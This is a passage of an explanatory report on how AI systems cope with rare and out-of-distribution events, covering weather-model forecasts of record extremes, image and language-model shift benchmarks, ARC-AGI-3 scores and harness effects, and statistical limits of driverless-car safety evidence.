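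This experiment shows that GraphCast's forecast for Dubai depended on rainfall in other places, which is good evidence for translocation but weaker evidence against extrapolation, because it capped the rain and left the storms in the data. In the altered data, even the wettest storms of this type produce only 30 mm. GraphCast applies the same weights everywhere, so it would apply this false limit to Dubai even if it could have extrapolated from unaltered data. There was no such experiment for AIFS. The researchers found that its rainfall prediction for Dubai responds to distant conditions, as GraphCast's does, but they acknowledge that this only shows what information the network could use.

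The five wettest storms of the same type in 2020–2023 are a second piece of evidence against extrapolation. Each brought at least 90 mm in 12 hours somewhere. Five days ahead, GraphCast predicted between 30 and 60 mm, although its training data went up to 126 mm. A model that falls this far short within its training range seems unlikely to predict values beyond it.

But some of the shortfall comes from smoothing. When the position of a band of heavy rain is uncertain, a model that predicts a sharp band in the wrong place is penalized twice under squared error, once where it predicted rain that didn't fall and once where the rain did fall. Spreading the rain thinly over a wide area reduces the expected error. For example, FuXi predicted about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead. The storm was equally rare in the training data both times, so rarity can't explain the difference.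 Sun and colleagues accept that smoothing may have hidden some ability to extrapolate. Their 2025 experiment is therefore the better evidence on that question, while the Dubai study shows that translocation can work for a real event and a model in practical use.

Translocation could be especially useful in places with short weather records, such as much of Africa, but it does not help with a storm stronger than any of its type on Earth since 1979.

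### A benchmark of broken records

Conclusions from single storms depend on which storms the researchers pick. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) instead covers every record broken in two test years, 2018 and 2020, on land outside Antarctica. A reading counted as a record if it went beyond the highest or lowest temperature, or the highest wind speed, in ERA5 for the same grid cell and calendar month in 1979–2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records (about 0.09% of that year's readings), 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

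Researchers compared the AI models GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over all days of 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at almost all lead times (the interval between the forecast and the event). The gap was widest at short lead times. The result was the same for 2018.

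The AI models predicted too little heat for heat records and too little cold for cold records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record, as if their forecasts for each place had a soft upper limit. HRES's error was nearly constant for cold records, and it tended to underestimate heat and wind only mildly. The AI models also forecast fewer records than occurred, whereas HRES forecast about the right number.

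The contrast with HRES is more informative than the growing errors alone, which wouldn't prove that the models have such a limit. Any imperfect forecast falls further short on days chosen for their extreme outcomes, and the shortfall grows as the outcomes become more extreme. The large counts also exaggerate the evidence, because a single heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells. Zhang and colleagues got the same ranking when they used only the largest record per month in each cell, but they still counted neighbouring cells separately.

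### Means and single runs

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that the comparison is between two different kinds of forecast. Suppose that tomorrow has a 10% chance of reaching 45°C and a 90% chance of reaching 35°C. The mean is 0.1 × 45 + 0.9 × 35 = 36°C. A model trained to minimise squared error should forecast 36°C, because the mean has the smallest expected squared error of any single number. If the old record is 40°C, such a model never forecasts a record on days like this, even though one in ten of those days sets a record.

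GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are deterministic models, which give one number for each place and time. Wessel and colleagues argue that this number estimates the mean of the possible outcomes. HRES also gives one number, but it comes from a single simulation of one possible course of the weather, in which the temperature can reach 45°C.

Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts whose spread expresses the uncertainty. They tested two probabilistic AI models, WeatherGen (the operational version of a model called GenCast) and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. They also tested the ECMWF ensemble after a standard statistical correction of its mean and spread, since weather services rarely use raw output. For record temperatures, they used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the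 stated probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not). The score covers all days, so a model can't improve it by forecasting records everywhere.

| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, 3 days ahead | Records hotter than every ensemble member, all lead times | Observed records per forecast record, 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble, raw | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
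| ECMWF ensemble, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The raw physics-based ensemble was too narrow and too cool, so it missed many records entirely. The correction removed most of these misses but made records seem too likely, and only 72 occurred for every 100 that the corrected forecasts implied. Both AI models implied close to the right number. When London passed its old July record on 19 July 2022, the temperature was above every member of the raw ECMWF ensemble in forecasts made 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the AI models gave substantial probability to values near it.

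These results depend partly on which dataset the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues first used ECMWF's operational analysis, its best estimate of current conditions. It contains 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 has 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. When they used ERA5 instead, the AI models' advantage shrank, and three days ahead the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records. This is partly because both AI models had been fine-tuned on the operational analysis and reproduced its peculiarities, especially in mountains. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again did better, by 7% and 10% three days ahead and by 16% and 19% half a day later, when most land areas are in daylight. The stations are the most independent of the three references, so the advantage is probably real, but it is smaller than the main comparison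 suggests.

### Weighing the two results

The 45°C example also shows how much of the earlier result the objection can explain. Suppose HRES simply drew its forecasts at random from the same two possibilities, giving 45°C on one day in ten and 35°C on the rest. It would forecast the right number of records. But on days that do reach 45°C, it would still be wrong nine times in ten, and its root-mean-square error would be √(0.9 × 10²) ≈ 9.5°C, against 9°C for a constant forecast of 36°C. Its average forecast on those days would also be 36°C, so its average shortfall would be the same as the constant forecast's.

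The difference between a mean and a single run therefore explains why deterministic AI models forecast too few records, but not why their errors on records were larger than those of HRES. HRES must have either had better information about those days or forecast higher temperatures in general. Wessel and colleagues report that HRES was above the ECMWF ensemble's mean in more than 80% of record cases. A randomly chosen member would be above it only about half the time, so chance alone does not explain the result.

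If HRES generally forecast higher temperatures, its success would result from how the cases were chosen. When days are selected because they turned out hot, a model that always exaggerates the heat scores well, and its false alarms on other days aren't counted. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore also selected cases by forecast, taking those in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had predicted a record, whether or not one followed. HRES again had the smaller error.

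This check deserves more weight than Wessel and colleagues give it. An accurate mean has the smallest expected squared error on any set of days chosen in advance from the same information. If GraphCast's forecasts had been accurate means, they should have done at least as well as HRES here. However, the check covers only one AI model and far fewer events, and it uses ECMWF's own analysis as the reference. HRES also runs on a finer grid, so it may have had information that GraphCast lacked.

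It is less certain that GraphCast failed because the events were new. Both studies define a record relative to 1979–2017 for every model, which matches the training data of Pangu-Weather and FuXi. But the version of GraphCast that made the 2020 forecasts was trained on data up to 2019, so a record may not have exceeded everything in its training data for that place. The operational version was fine-tuned on 2016–2021, which includes the test year, and even with this advantage it did worse than HRES. Errors on events that were in its training data can't be failures to extrapolate, so smoothing or the small weight of rare cases in training must have contributed. Likewise, a 2022 record need not have been new to an AI model trained on years after 2017.

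Most of these records were also new only locally. A record March temperature in one place may be ordinary there in May, or in March a few hundred kilometres to the south. In the Dubai study's terms, such events are regional gray swans, which a model might predict by translocation. Neither comparison separates them from events with no counterpart anywhere. The probabilistic models' success on record heat is therefore compatible with FourCastNet's failure on Category 5 storms. Air temperature varies smoothly and has many analogues elsewhere, whereas nothing in FourCastNet's reduced training data resembled a very strong tropical cyclone.

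Wessel and colleagues studied only one variable in one year. They conclude that failures of extrapolation do not currently make AI forecasts of record heat worse than those of the physics-based ensemble, though they say their results don't rule out such failures. Their evidence on record heat is better than Zhang and colleagues' because it tests probabilistic forecasts, which people preparing for heat need. Zhang and colleagues' finding still holds for single-number AI forecasts, and their wind and cold records have had no comparable probabilistic test.

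### Paths and peak winds of cyclones

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) extends the probabilistic comparison to tropical cyclones. It tests three AI models on 178 storms of at least hurricane strength and scores the probability each ensemble gave to the storm's actual location. On the 41 storms from 2025 that could be compared, FGN, the network behind WeatherNext 2, did better than ECMWF's ensemble about 90% of the time, and the operational GenCast did better 78% of the time. For 2021–2023, an earlier GenCast trained only on ERA5 did better than ECMWF's ensemble on 68% of 106 storms.

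Forecasting a cyclone's path well requires little extrapolation, because the large-scale winds that steer it are not rare. Forecasts of its strength were less successful. Both FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. The spread of the AI ensembles was still not well calibrated. Chalumeau and colleagues selected only storms that occurred, so their test doesn't measure false alarms.

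Coarse training data are one reason AI models predict cyclone winds that are too weak. The grid points are about 28 km apart, too far to capture the narrow ring of strongest wind around a cyclone's centre, so even a model that reproduced its training data perfectly would underestimate the winds. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, addressed this with WeatherNext Cyclones, which they trained on gridded data and a database of the measured strength and size of nearly 5,000 cyclones.

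In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, Alet and colleagues' model had an average position error of 230 km five days ahead, against 370 km for the ECMWF ensemble and 335 km for GenCast. It also predicted strength and size more accurately than a specialised American physics-based model with a much finer grid. On average, its forecasts were as accurate as those the leading operational models issued at least a day later. These results come from the model's developers, so independent confirmation would be valuable. They have published its forecasts in real time since June 2025, so others can check them.

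This is strong evidence that AI models don't have to underestimate the strength of cyclones, but it doesn't show that they can extrapolate. For each test year, the developers retrained the model on data up to the end of the previous year, as a weather service would want, and most of the test storms were presumably matched in strength by others among the thousands in the database. The FourCastNet experiment isolates the effect of missing examples, because all its versions learned from the same coarse data and only the one trained without any strong tropical cyclones failed so badly.

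### Other record-breaking events

Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers that compare AI and physics-based forecasts of extreme weather. For extremes within the range of the training data, they found that AI models were mostly better on temperature and cyclone paths, while physics-based models were often better on intensity. Only a handful of the papers cover record-breaking events, and in these, physics-based models mostly do better. Nearly all of the evidence concerns deterministic models. The review excluded preprints, so it missed much of the newest work on probabilistic models, where Messori and colleagues know of contrasting results.

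Results from individual events are mixed. During the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of North America, which broke national records by several degrees, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were about as accurate as HRES locally but less accurate over the whole region and period. HRES, however, did worse on the sharp fall in temperature after the peak. In the July 2021 rains in Henan, China, which broke the national record for hourly rainfall, GraphCast predicted the location of the rain better than HRES but underestimated the total, even in a forecast that started when the event began.

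A cold front that crossed the American High Plains in December 2022 lowered temperatures by more than 34°C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted its arrival better than physics-based models, which moved the front too slowly. However, the AI models did not reproduce the extreme temperature contrast across the front. The researchers who studied the event suspect that the AI models had learned the typical speed of such fronts. If so, reliance on typical cases would explain both their better timing and their failure to reproduce the contrast.

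Which error matters more depends on the cost of protection relative to the loss it prevents. One analysis in the review compared AIFS with HRES on this basis. HRES caught more of the extreme events and was more valuable where protection was cheap, while AIFS raised fewer false alarms and was more valuable where protection was expensive. Suppose that, in the earlier example, precautions cost 1 unit and prevent a loss of 50 on a 45°C day. They are worth taking whenever the probability of such a day exceeds 2%, so a forecast probability of 10% justifies them, but a forecast of 36°C gives no reason to act.

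Forecasters can also combine the two kinds of model, which produced some of the largest and most consistent gains in the review. For the floods in northern China in July 2023, researchers fed Pangu-Weather's large-scale forecast into a regional physics-based model. The combination gave useful forecasts of where more than 400 mm of rain would fall up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when the large-scale forecast came from a conventional global model.

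## Benchmark studies: image and language models on unfamiliar inputs

Sun and colleagues could delete the strong cyclones from FourCastNet's training data because they knew exactly what the data contained. Outsiders rarely know this about image and language models trained on much of the web, so most researchers leave the training data unchanged and collect test data that differ from them in some chosen way.

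### How a shift benchmark works

A shift benchmark pairs two test sets for the same task, one from the same source as the training data and one from a different source. The gap in accuracy between them is the usual measure of harm. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new test set for ImageNet, called ImageNet-V2, following the original instructions to make it as similar as they could. Image classifiers still lost 11 to 14 percentage points on it. ObjectNet, from the same year, contains photos of household objects from unusual angles, against unusual backgrounds and in odd positions, such as a chair lying on its side. Classifiers of the time lost 40 to 45 points on it.

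*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collected datasets in which the test data differ from the training data in ways that occur in real use. They include tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data, and animal photographs from cameras in new places. A standard network trained to detect tumours was about 93% accurate on slides from the training hospitals and about 70% on slides from the new one.

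The new slides may be harder to read, so a gap like this doesn't prove that unfamiliarity caused the errors. To check, researchers can train a second network on slides from the new hospital. If it reached only 75% there, harder slides would account for 18 of the 23 lost points, and better coverage in training could recover only five. Even with this control, the benchmark can't separate the effects of the staining, the scanner and the patients, which all change between hospitals. ObjectNet's photographers deliberately varied position, angle and background, so its results are easier to trace to a cause.

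### When familiar accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on satellite images and on wildlife photographs. Models that were more accurate on familiar data were usually more accurate on unfamiliar data too, regardless of their architecture, the amount of training data or the length of training. Ordinary test scores can therefore often help in choosing between models that will face unfamiliar data.

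Normally distributed data show how this can happen. Suppose a classifier computes a score that is positive for one class and negative for the other. If the score for the correct class averages m with a standard deviation of s, the classifier's accuracy is Φ(m/s), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A shift that doubles the noise in every feature halves m/s for every classifier. A model with m/s = 1 falls from 84% to 69% accuracy, and one with m/s = 2 falls from 98% to 84%, so the second model remains more accurate. If we plot m/s after the shift against m/s before it, all the models lie on one straight line.

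Models stop falling on a line when a shift affects some features more than others. Suppose there are two independent features, each with a mean of 1 for the correct class and a standard deviation of 1. Model A uses only the first and is 84% accurate. Model B adds the two, so m/s = 2/√2 and its accuracy is 92%. If the second feature's relation to the class then reverses, A stays at 84% but B drops to 50%, so choosing B for its higher original test score would mean choosing the model that is less accurate after the shift.

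Miller and colleagues also use a model with normally distributed data, and trace changes in the correlation to changes in the data's covariance (how much the features vary and how they vary together). They find weaker correlations for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 images and for the tissue slides in WILDS. The result for the slides is troubling, because the correlation would be most useful to a hospital choosing between diagnostic models. The correlation holds for many observed shifts, but it needs to be checked for each new kind.

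### Wider training or familiar tests

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a network trained to match images from the web with their captions. It lost much less accuracy on unfamiliar images than earlier networks had. One version of CLIP and an older network trained on ImageNet were both about 76% accurate on ImageNet, but CLIP scored 72% on ObjectNet, which shows objects at odd angles, against the older network's 33%, and 60% on sketches against 25%. CLIP may have learned features that remain useful when the style or background changes. But the web has many sketches and pictures of objects at odd angles, so the test images may have resembled CLIP's training data.

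In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether CLIP does well on shifted tests because its training data contains near-copies of the test images. They removed the training images that resembled the test images more closely than ImageNet's own training images do, then trained CLIP models on the rest. These models lost little accuracy and still did far better on the shifted tests than ImageNet-trained models with similar ImageNet scores, so near-copies can't account for most of CLIP's advantage.

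However, the pruning left many images in the same styles as the test images. Removing the sketches most similar to a test sketch of a dog still leaves sketches of other dogs, and of cats and houses. In a 2024 follow-up, the same group removed whole styles: they trained a model only on natural photographs and tested it on drawings and paintings. Accuracy on those styles fell substantially, and the researchers concluded that much of CLIP's apparent generalisation came from having seen each style in training.

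The two results are consistent. CLIP can generalise to a new combination of a familiar object and a familiar style, but it is much weaker on a style missing from its training data. A high score on sketches is therefore good evidence of how it will perform on new sketches, but weak evidence of how it will perform on images from, say, a new type of medical scanner. Similarly, FourCastNet could learn from strong cyclones in another ocean basin but not from weak ones alone.

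### Language models trained on known data

The same doubt applies to language models that write out intermediate steps before answering, a practice called chain-of-thought reasoning. A correct solution may come from a general procedure or from imitating similar solutions in the training data. To distinguish the two, Zhao and colleagues trained language models from scratch for *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025). They used DataAlchemy, an artificial environment whose contents they fully controlled, and tested the models on questions that differed from the training data in task, length or format.

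Suppose a model learns to shift every letter of a four-letter word one place along the alphabet, and separately learns to reverse such a word. Asking it to do both in succession would change the task, using a six-letter word would change the length, and putting dashes between the letters would change the format. A person who understood the two operations would be able to handle all three changes.

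Zhao and colleagues found that models' reasoning worked on questions like those in training but broke down on questions unlike them. They think the models produce steps resembling those they have seen, so success depends on how far and in what way a question departs from the training distribution. The researchers knew all the training data, so they could rule out help from hidden examples. This makes their result stronger evidence about cause than a test of a commercial model would be.

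The result is weaker evidence about where large models fail. A change of format that is new to a model trained on one artificial language may be familiar to a model trained on the web. Developers also train current reasoning models on huge numbers of problems with checkable answers, which can reward a model for trying several approaches and correcting itself. The finding most likely to apply to large models is that accuracy depends on what the training covered. Researchers still have to measure how far from the training data reasoning fails for each model, and experiments on models trained in an artificial environment cannot justify the word "mirage".

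### Facts that appear only once

A language model can also be asked a question that is ordinary in form but concerns a fact its training data hardly mention. No general procedure can supply such a fact. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays.

In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues related such errors to the Good–Turing estimate, an old method for estimating how much a sample has missed. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. In the earlier delivery-robot example, about 37,000 kinds of unusual situation occur exactly once in a million trips, so the estimate is 3.7%, or one trip in 27, which matches the true figure.

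Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a language model should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This applies to a model that has had only its initial training on text, provided its probabilities are well calibrated and it always gives an answer. More data would help with the facts it repeats, but it would also add new facts that appear only once. A model that says "I don't know" can avoid the errors without learning the facts. The argument covers arbitrary facts, not puzzles whose rules a model can discover by trying things out.

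### A test made of unfamiliar games

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a benchmark of such puzzles. In its two predecessors, a solver had to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The foundation kept the official test puzzles private, but they resembled the public ones. A developer could have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this until the training data densely covered that type of puzzle.

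The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as the puzzles' colour code does, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The model's training data evidently included such puzzles, though this doesn't show how much they contributed to its score.

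ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural symbols. The developers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for the foundation's competition. The foundation calls the private games out-of-distribution because they use mostly different mechanics from the public ones. But they may not be out-of-distribution relative to all of a model's training data, which may include thousands of other games.

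A model's score on a level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the model's own number, then squared, with a cap for models that use fewer actions than people. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%. The foundation stops a model at about five times the human number, so every finished level earns at least 4%. An unfinished level earns nothing, and later levels count for more. The best model at the March 2026 release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, so it must have failed to finish at least seven-eighths of the levels, counted by weight.

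Ten people tried each game, and the foundation required at least two of them to finish it. The human figure of 100% therefore means that some people could solve each game, not that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average human tester's score on the public games at 48%.

### The effect of the harness

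Scores rose quickly after March, but they depend on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. The harness also determines what information from earlier moves is available to the model.

| Model | Scores reported in | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
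| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores from a news report by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Under the Standard harness, which is the same for all companies, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

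OpenAI had pointed out this difference in July. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with GPT-6 Astra confirm that memory matters. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, far above its best result with the Standard harness.

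The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol uses scores from different harnesses. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase for about two months.

Comparing the harnesses also provides a small test of distribution shift. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, but the Standard harness erases it after every move, which puts the models in unfamiliar conditions. Astra's best score on the same games was 37 points lower under the Standard harness. Some of that drop would occur even if the conditions were familiar, because the models also lose useful information, and the comparison doesn't separate the two causes. Still, a company can't assume that a model will perform as well in its own software as it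 did in the developer's.

Models can score much higher with harnesses that people design for particular games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 99% on the public games with existing models, using a harness that directed them to write each game's rules as a program and test it. ARC Prize has not verified the figure, the games were public, and the researchers reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better result. The ARC Prize Foundation found that such gains can be very uneven. One harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

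### Why the rise refutes a ceiling but doesn't establish reliability

In the September results, Astra with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This contradicted ARC Prize's expectation before the launch that even a model able to solve a game might need many more actions than people. Astra kept compact notes on where objects were and how they interacted, and used them to plan its moves. The results also refute any claim made in March that such models would never get far on games unlike the public examples. The improvement under the Standard harness shows that better memory was not the only reason for the progress.

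It isn't clear from the scores why the models improved. Developers may have made them better at learning in general, trained them on large numbers of similar games, or done both. ARC Prize reports official scores only for systems that have not been specially prepared for the benchmark, but it can't inspect the training data of commercial models. Preparation can raise scores considerably. In ARC Prize's own ARC-AGI-3 competition, entrants build systems specifically for the test. The winner scored 72.56%, 1.40 points ahead of the runner-up, according to Faisal's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

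Success on new games would still have value if the models had practised on similar ones, since people also learn by practising. But it would support a narrower conclusion, just as the style experiment narrowed the conclusion about CLIP. The models would have learned to cope with new combinations of familiar mechanics, and they might still fail at a game built on a different principle.

Even a perfect score gives little information about rare failures. A model that failed one comparable game in a hundred would solve all 55 games in the semi-private set more than half the time (0.99⁵⁵ ≈ 0.58), and one that failed one in twenty would do so about 6% of the time. These figures assume future games come from the same distribution as the test games. The score also doesn't measure the size of a loss, since a wrong move in a game only wastes an action or loses a life.

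ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues more broadly that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over the messier ones that make up much real work, because a computer has to be able to mark the answers.

Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test in which nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot. The models practised each task five times, then faced scenes with new layouts and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100. All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, but none put any laundry into the washing machine. The test has no matching scores for familiar scenes, so it can't show how many of the failures came from the new surroundings.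 The researchers identified grasping as a persistent difficulty. In a separate trial, they told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine, including GPT-6.2 Astra, broke it at least once.

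## Road records: rare failures of driverless cars

A benchmark with a few dozen games or scenes can't measure failures that happen once in thousands of attempts. Driverless taxis have a far longer record. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is enough to measure how often its cars are in crashes that injure people, but not how often they are in fatal crashes. The record also includes very few single events that affected a whole fleet.

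### What a record without failures proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The probability of no failures at all is (1 − p)^n. If some value of p would make a clean record less than 5% likely, a clean record is good evidence against that value. The highest p that remains plausible therefore satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a robot handles 300 dishes without breaking one, we can be 95% confident that its breakage rate is at most about 1%.

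*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, treats each mile of driving as a trial. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. To support the claim that it is no deadlier than human drivers, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which is three divided by the 2013 death rate per mile. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would support the same claim about injuries.

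A fleet with half the human death rate would have a 78% chance of failing this test, because it would probably have at least one death in 275 million miles. After one death, the upper bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the same claim takes about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. A fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need more than 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that it was safer at all. Larger improvements take fewer miles to show. By an exact version of the calculation, a fleet with 80% fewer deaths per mile would have a better than 80% chance after 580 million miles.

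When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles. Waymo now drives about 50 million miles in three months. At that pace, it could reach 580 million miles within two years, but 11 billion would take more than fifty years. All these miles come after release, so passengers and other road users bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. Kalra and Paddock expected this and recommended pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as they learn.

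The calculation also assumes that the car, the roads and the human benchmark stay the same. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and was 1.20 in 2024. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that every software update potentially invalidates earlier experience, which is a more serious objection. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets an update every week, no version accumulates more than 4 million miles. Without failures, that would support an upper bound of 75 failures per 100 million miles, which is about the human rate for reported injuries and about seventy times the rate for deaths. Discarding all earlier miles seems too strict, since most updates leave most of the driving unchanged, but keeping them requires evidence that the updates didn't matter.

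### Why fixing failures may not help much

Engineers usually fix the faults they find. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, argues that whether these fixes make a fleet steadily safer as its mileage grows depends on how many different faults there are to find.

Suppose a fleet meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles, the surprises fall into K equally common types, and engineers fix each type perfectly the first time it appears. After n million miles, the chance that a given type has not yet appeared is e^(−n/K). This is also the share of the original danger that remains.

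| Number of types | Danger left after 10 million miles | Danger left after 1 billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | practically none |
| 100 | 90% | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 99.99% | 99% |

Koopman's example compares 100 types of surprise with 100,000 after a billion miles of testing. With 100 types, each has appeared about ten times, and with luck the engineers have fixed them all. With 100,000, only 1% have appeared, and fixing those has raised the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Koopman calls this a heavy tail, but in this report's terms it is a long tail of cases.

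In practice, some types of surprise are more common than others, so early progress can be misleading. Suppose ten common types cause half of the surprises and 100,000 rare types cause the other half. After 100 million miles, engineers have fixed nearly all the common types and the danger has halved. Fixes made over the next 900 million miles reduce the remaining danger by less than 0.5%.

Many of the rare cases are ordinary things in an unusual arrangement. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The training data surely contain people, poles and stop signs, but may contain too few examples of the combination.

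The calculation assumes that every fix works perfectly, which makes the engineers' task look easier than it is. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the true cause is hard to find when the remedy is to retrain a model. The calculation also assumes that fixing one type never helps with another, which makes the task look harder. Training on one flooded street ought to help on other flooded streets, so a model that generalises well faces fewer separate types. Nobody knows K for any real car, and it can't be derived from this argument. A car can also respond safely to something it has never encountered, for example by slowing down, which is why Koopman wants cars to recognise surprises.

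Researchers can measure the total danger even when it comes from a long tail of rare cases. In the example with 100,000 types, 270 million miles would include about 270 surprises, nearly all of different types. Any injuries they caused would be in the crash record, even if engineers could do little to prevent more. The record is therefore a fair test of whether the remaining rare cases together are causing many injuries.

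### The crash record

So far they are not. Waymo compares the crash rates of its driverless cars with estimated rates for human drivers in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. The results through June 2026 count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Reduction against human drivers | Estimated number of crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
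| Airbag deployment | 82% | 357 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Injured pedestrian | 93% | 87 |
| Injured cyclist | 86% | 56 |
| Injured motorcyclist | 82% | 36 |

These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes over the same distance, while Waymo's cars had about 185. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the numbers are about 58 and 3. Chance can't explain this gap, even though three is a small number. If Waymo's true average over this distance were nine such crashes, a count of three or fewer would be very unlikely, and even nine would be 84% fewer than human drivers would have had.

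This is the company's own analysis, though it draws on crash reports that the company must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. A peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues found similar results when it compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks for eleven types of crash. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares crash types across companies, the largest reduction in that study was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo puts the reduction in intersection crashes with injuries at 96%.

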